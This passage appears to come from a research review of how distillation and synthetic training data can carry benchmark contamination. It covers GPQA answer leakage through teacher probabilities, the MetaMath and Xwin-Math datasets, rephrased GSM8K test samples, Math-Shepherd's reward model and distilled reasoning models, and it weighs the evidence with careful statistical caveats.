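| GPT-2, 12 layers | GPT-2, 12 layers | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 39.4 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | 35.9 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 37.0 |

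The BERT student must have learned test answers from the teacher's scores, since nothing else in its training could have taught it so much science. Its accuracy on new questions of the same kind would presumably fall back to about 25%, a replica gap of nearly 50 points, but the researchers did not test this.

The content of the intermediate dataset mattered less than one might expect. With MedMCQA's answer options replaced by random characters, the student still solved 56.6% of GPQA. With identical strings for all the options, it solved 50.0%. A student trained on only 500 MedMCQA questions solved 49.0%. The effect also persisted through repeated distillation. In a chain where each student trained the next, the fifth still solved 72.2% with α at 1. Mixing in the correct answers, with α at 0.6, lowered the fifth student's score to 54.0%.

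This is a very artificial setting. The teachers had trained on the test until most of them solved nearly all of it, whereas a leak in a normal teacher would be a tiny part of its training data. The method also needs the teacher's scores, which the developer of a closed model may not provide. The Llama students are closer to the models in use today, but they score much lower, and the main results omit their starting scores, so the size of their gains is uncertain. Choosing one of four options is quite different from writing out a GSM8K solution, where the student has to produce the number.

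### Does the effect survive when the data are unrelated to the test?

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, repeated the idea with newer models and included distillation from text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B as teachers, either on a GPQA set that includes the Diamond questions or on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a school science test. They then distilled each teacher into a student of the same size and a smaller one.

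They compared four channels by combining two kinds of supervision, text and probabilities, with two kinds of data. One dataset contained only number sequences, and the other contained answers to everyday questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. Each set had 3,000 examples. The table shows the change in each student's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test and student | Accuracy before | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
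|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| GPQA, Gemma-4B | 29.3 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| GPQA, Gemma-2B | 25.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| ARC, Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| ARC, Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| ARC, Gemma-4B | 89.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| ARC, Gemma-2B | 77.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.9 |

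On average, all four channels raised accuracy on both tests, but the individual GPQA gains are weak evidence. A gain of 5.1 points is ten questions out of 198. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 4.5 points. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

The researchers checked whether extra training alone could explain the gains by distilling Qwen3-0.6B from a clean teacher that had not trained on the test. When trained on number sequences, the GPQA-trained teacher's student solved only two or three more GPQA questions than the clean teacher's student. The difference was much clearer on ARC, which has 1,172 test questions. After training on number sequences as text, the ARC-trained teacher's student solved 56.3% and the clean teacher's 47.4%, a difference of about four standard errors.

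The ARC teacher had seen only training questions, so leaked test questions can't explain that difference. The student seems to have benefited from its teacher's practice on the task, even though the data passed between them contained no science. This is the best evidence that distillation can carry something like benchmark style. Part of the gain may come from handling multiple-choice questions better, since the clean teacher had no special practice at those either. The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC, perhaps because their scores were already high.

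How the number sequences transmit this benefit is unclear. Mansurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which traits passed through such sequences only between models with the same starting parameters. Yet Qwen3-0.6B gained the most on ARC, even though it is a different size from its teacher and so can't have started with the same parameters.

### How did GPT models write training data for MetaMath and Xwin-Math?

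Student models for maths usually learn from text about mathematics, so their connection to the benchmark is much more direct. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to expand the GSM8K and MATH training sets from about 15,000 problems to 395,000 examples. Of these, 240,000 came from GSM8K, or about 32 for each original question.

One original question asks how much James pays for five 4-pound packs of beef at $5.50 a pound. GPT-3.5 wrote several new solutions to such questions and also reworded the questions. Other versions gave the total of $110 and asked for the number of packs. The team kept only examples whose answers matched the known ones. Fine-tuning on the full set raised Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model from 14.6% to 66.5% on GSM8K.

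MetaMath-13B provides the clearest link between this kind of data and a loss on altered problems. After Huang and colleagues made simple changes to problems from MATH's training set, the model lost most of its accuracy on them. It lost none on altered problems from the test set, which were not the source of its training data. The MetaMath data contain an average of about 20 versions of each MATH training question, and the reworded and backward questions keep the original numbers, so a student model could easily learn to rely on those numbers. However, repeated training on the original questions with human solutions might have had the same effect, so the teacher model may not be essential.

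To train Xwin-Math, Li, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for new problems instead of rewrites (*Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, 2024). Each request contained one training question and asked for a similar problem that a student could solve without seeing the original. GPT-4 Turbo checked the new problem by trying to solve it, corrected it if necessary, and then wrote a full solution. This turned GSM8K's training questions into 960,000 examples, about 128 per question.

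The new problems were nearly as useful as the real ones. Llama-2-7B reached 49.5% on GSM8K after training on 7,500 of them, compared with 50.2% after training on the real problems. After training on all 960,000 new problems, it reached 82.6%.

Much of this improvement seems to come from greater reliability. After training on only 7,500 examples, the 7-billion-parameter model gave at least one correct answer in 256 attempts for 97.7% of the test questions, although only 48.2% of its attempts were correct. When the team added more data, the share of correct attempts rose sharply, while the share of questions solved at least once hardly changed. Some of those single successes must have been lucky, because many GSM8K answers are small whole numbers. Still, the result suggests that distillation partly taught the student to apply existing skills more consistently.

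The team also tried Xwin-Math-70B on the Hungarian school-leaving exam, which has 33 problems. The scores depended heavily on which benchmark had inspired the training data:

| Training data | Exam score |
|---|---|
| 480,000 GSM8K-style examples | 22 |
| 120,000 MATH-style examples | 51 |
| 480,000 MATH-style examples | 59 |
| 240,000 of each style | 65 |

GPT-4 scored 68%. Li and colleagues conclude that their model shows no significant overfitting to the benchmarks, and the mixed version's score supports this. The score of the version with only GSM8K-style data shows that practising one style can teach a narrow skill. But the exam is much harder than GSM8K and covers more areas of mathematics, so that low score is weak evidence of how the version would do on a replica.

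The Xwin-Math models that averaged a 5.3-point gap on GSM1k may not have been trained with this recipe. Zhang and colleagues tested the V1.0 models, and the 7-billion-parameter one solved 55.2% of GSM8K, far below the 82.6% reported with the recipe. A different prompt is unlikely to account for 27 points, so V1.0 was probably trained on less or different data. Distillation is a plausible cause of the gap, but these results do not establish it.

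### What if a rewritten problem matches a test question?

A teacher model that rewrites training questions can accidentally produce a near-copy of a test question, because some training questions already resemble test questions. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* gives an example from GSM8K. In a test question, Emil will be half his father's age and twice his brother's when he turns 24, and the solver must find the sum of the father's and brother's current ages. A training question has the same structure but different numbers and names (Diane, Alex and Allison).

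One MATH training question asks how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11, and a test question asks the same thing in slightly different words. Using GPT-4 as the judge, the researchers found such a match in MATH's training set for 79 of the 5,000 test questions. They found matches for 769 (15.4%) in MathInstruct, a collection of maths training data that draws on MATH. They also found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems in CodeAlpaca, a machine-written dataset. Some of these may be coincidences, since HumanEval includes common tasks such as adding up the numbers from 1 to n.

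To measure the effect of rewording alone, the researchers had a language model rephrase GSM8K's test questions. In the question about Janet's ducks, for example, "lay" became "produce" and "per day" became "each day". They then trained Llama 2 on the rephrased questions and tested it on the originals. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 14.6% to 86.7%.

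These gains are far larger than any gap on GSM1k, but the student models had trained on a version of the whole test. Some of the gain would carry over to fresh problems. According to Li and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached 72.3% with MetaMath's data, so ordinary math training could account for much of the rise to 95.3%. A synthetic dataset with a few accidental matches would have a much smaller effect.

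### Did Math-Shepherd's reward model carry solutions from GSM8K?

Leaked questions do not easily explain Math-Shepherd's 7.2-point gap, because the model gives GSM8K's test text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gap was caused by the separate reward model that scored Math-Shepherd's solution steps during training, but they did not test this.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, describe how they built the reward model:

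1. They trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on GSM8K's and MATH's training problems, and each model wrote 15 solutions to every problem.
2. For each step in these solutions, another model wrote eight continuations.
3. They labelled the step as good if at least one continuation reached the known answer.
4. They trained the reward model to predict these labels from about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions.

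The reward model then scored each step that Mistral-7B wrote during reinforcement learning, and Mistral-7B learned to write steps that scored higher. Unlike in ordinary distillation, Mistral-7B never copies the reward model's text, but the scores can still pass on what the reward model has learned.

One of the team's checks makes the hypothesis more plausible. When they removed questions from the training data of the model that writes continuations, its labels for steps in those questions became clearly worse, so they concluded that the model should see the questions in advance. The labels thus depend partly on familiarity with GSM8K's training problems, and the reward model may have favoured steps that suit those problems. The published method did not train on solutions to test questions, though, so the evidence supports the transfer of GSM8K's style more than a leak of its test answers.

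The larger change came before reinforcement learning, when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on MetaMath's data and brought it to 77.9% on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.1%. If none of that 6.2-point gain carried over to fresh problems, the reward model would explain about 6 points of the gap, or more if it also made the model worse at fresh problems. If nine-tenths carried over, as with Xwin-Math-7B's gain, it would explain about 0.6 points, and most of the gap would have to come from elsewhere. The MetaMath stage is an obvious candidate. Testing the model on GSM1k before and after reinforcement learning would show how much of the gap reinforcement learning added.

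The MetaMath stage may also explain why the model gives GSM8K's text a low probability. Yu and colleagues train their models to maximise

Σ log P(r | q)

where q is a question and r is its solution. This objective rewards the student for predicting the solution after reading the question, but never for predicting the question itself. The solutions are also in GPT-3.5's words, not those of GSM8K's writers. If Wang and colleagues used the same objective, their model could have practised on GSM8K's problems many times without finding the benchmark's text much more predictable. A low probability is therefore poor evidence against this kind of familiarity.

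Answer format probably doesn't explain the gap. MetaMath's solutions end with "The answer is" and the number, much like the examples in Zhang and colleagues' alternative prompt. Math-Shepherd's gap under that prompt was 7.4 points, about the same as under the standard prompt.

### Do distilled reasoning models lose more on fresh problems?

DeepSeek made the best-known distilled reasoning models by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on text from DeepSeek-R1, which generates long chains of reasoning before it answers. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), this worked better than applying R1's reinforcement learning directly to a small model.

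Other developers have since distilled reasoning on very different scales. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes one dataset with 3.2 million solutions to 540,000 problems. s1-32B was trained on only 1,000 questions with reasoning, yet it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition problems by up to 27%. So few examples can hardly have taught it that much new mathematics, and they probably helped it use what it had already learned.

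The published scores of R1's distilled models don't show whether those models lose accuracy on fresh replica sets. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports their results on public tests, including AIME 2024 and MATH-500. The developers tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but they warn that benchmarks released before 2024 may still be contaminated, which includes MATH-500 because its problems come from the 2021 MATH benchmark. Yao and colleagues found that a later version of R1 lost 4.5 points on altered AIME 2024 problems, but determining whether the distilled models lose more than R1 would require a similar figure for them.

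The Phi-4 models allow a rough comparison of a distilled model with an undistilled one of the same size. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning Phi-4 on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, then added reinforcement learning to make Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Phi-4-reasoning lost about 11 points more than Phi-4 on Khanna and colleagues' reworded MATH problems, which would be consistent with distillation doing harm. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had the same distillation, lost slightly less than Phi-4. Phi-4 is also not a clean control, because it had already learned from a great deal of teacher-written text.

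There is even less evidence about other recent models. The fresh tests of Mistral's models described earlier do not include Ministral 3. MiniMax M2 lost far more accuracy than its rivals on altered AIME problems, but nothing in Cheng and colleagues' results suggests that distillation in particular was the cause.

Testing probabilities is unlikely to fill the gap. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested this by training R1's Llama and Qwen students on some of the questions from Minerva Math and GPQA Diamond. The students then gave higher probabilities to those questions, but the increase was similar for questions from the same benchmarks that they had not trained on. It would therefore be hard to tell the two groups apart by looking for unusually high probabilities.

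R1's students would allow a better experiment because they share a teacher but started from different models. Researchers could test each student, the model it started from and R1 on MATH problems and on a matched set of fresh ones. If training on R1's text passes on familiarity with MATH, accuracy should drop more between MATH and the fresh set for both the Llama and the Qwen students than for the models they started from. If only the Qwen students show a large drop, and the Qwen models already showed it before distillation, the more likely source is Qwen's own training, which may have included MATH's test problems.
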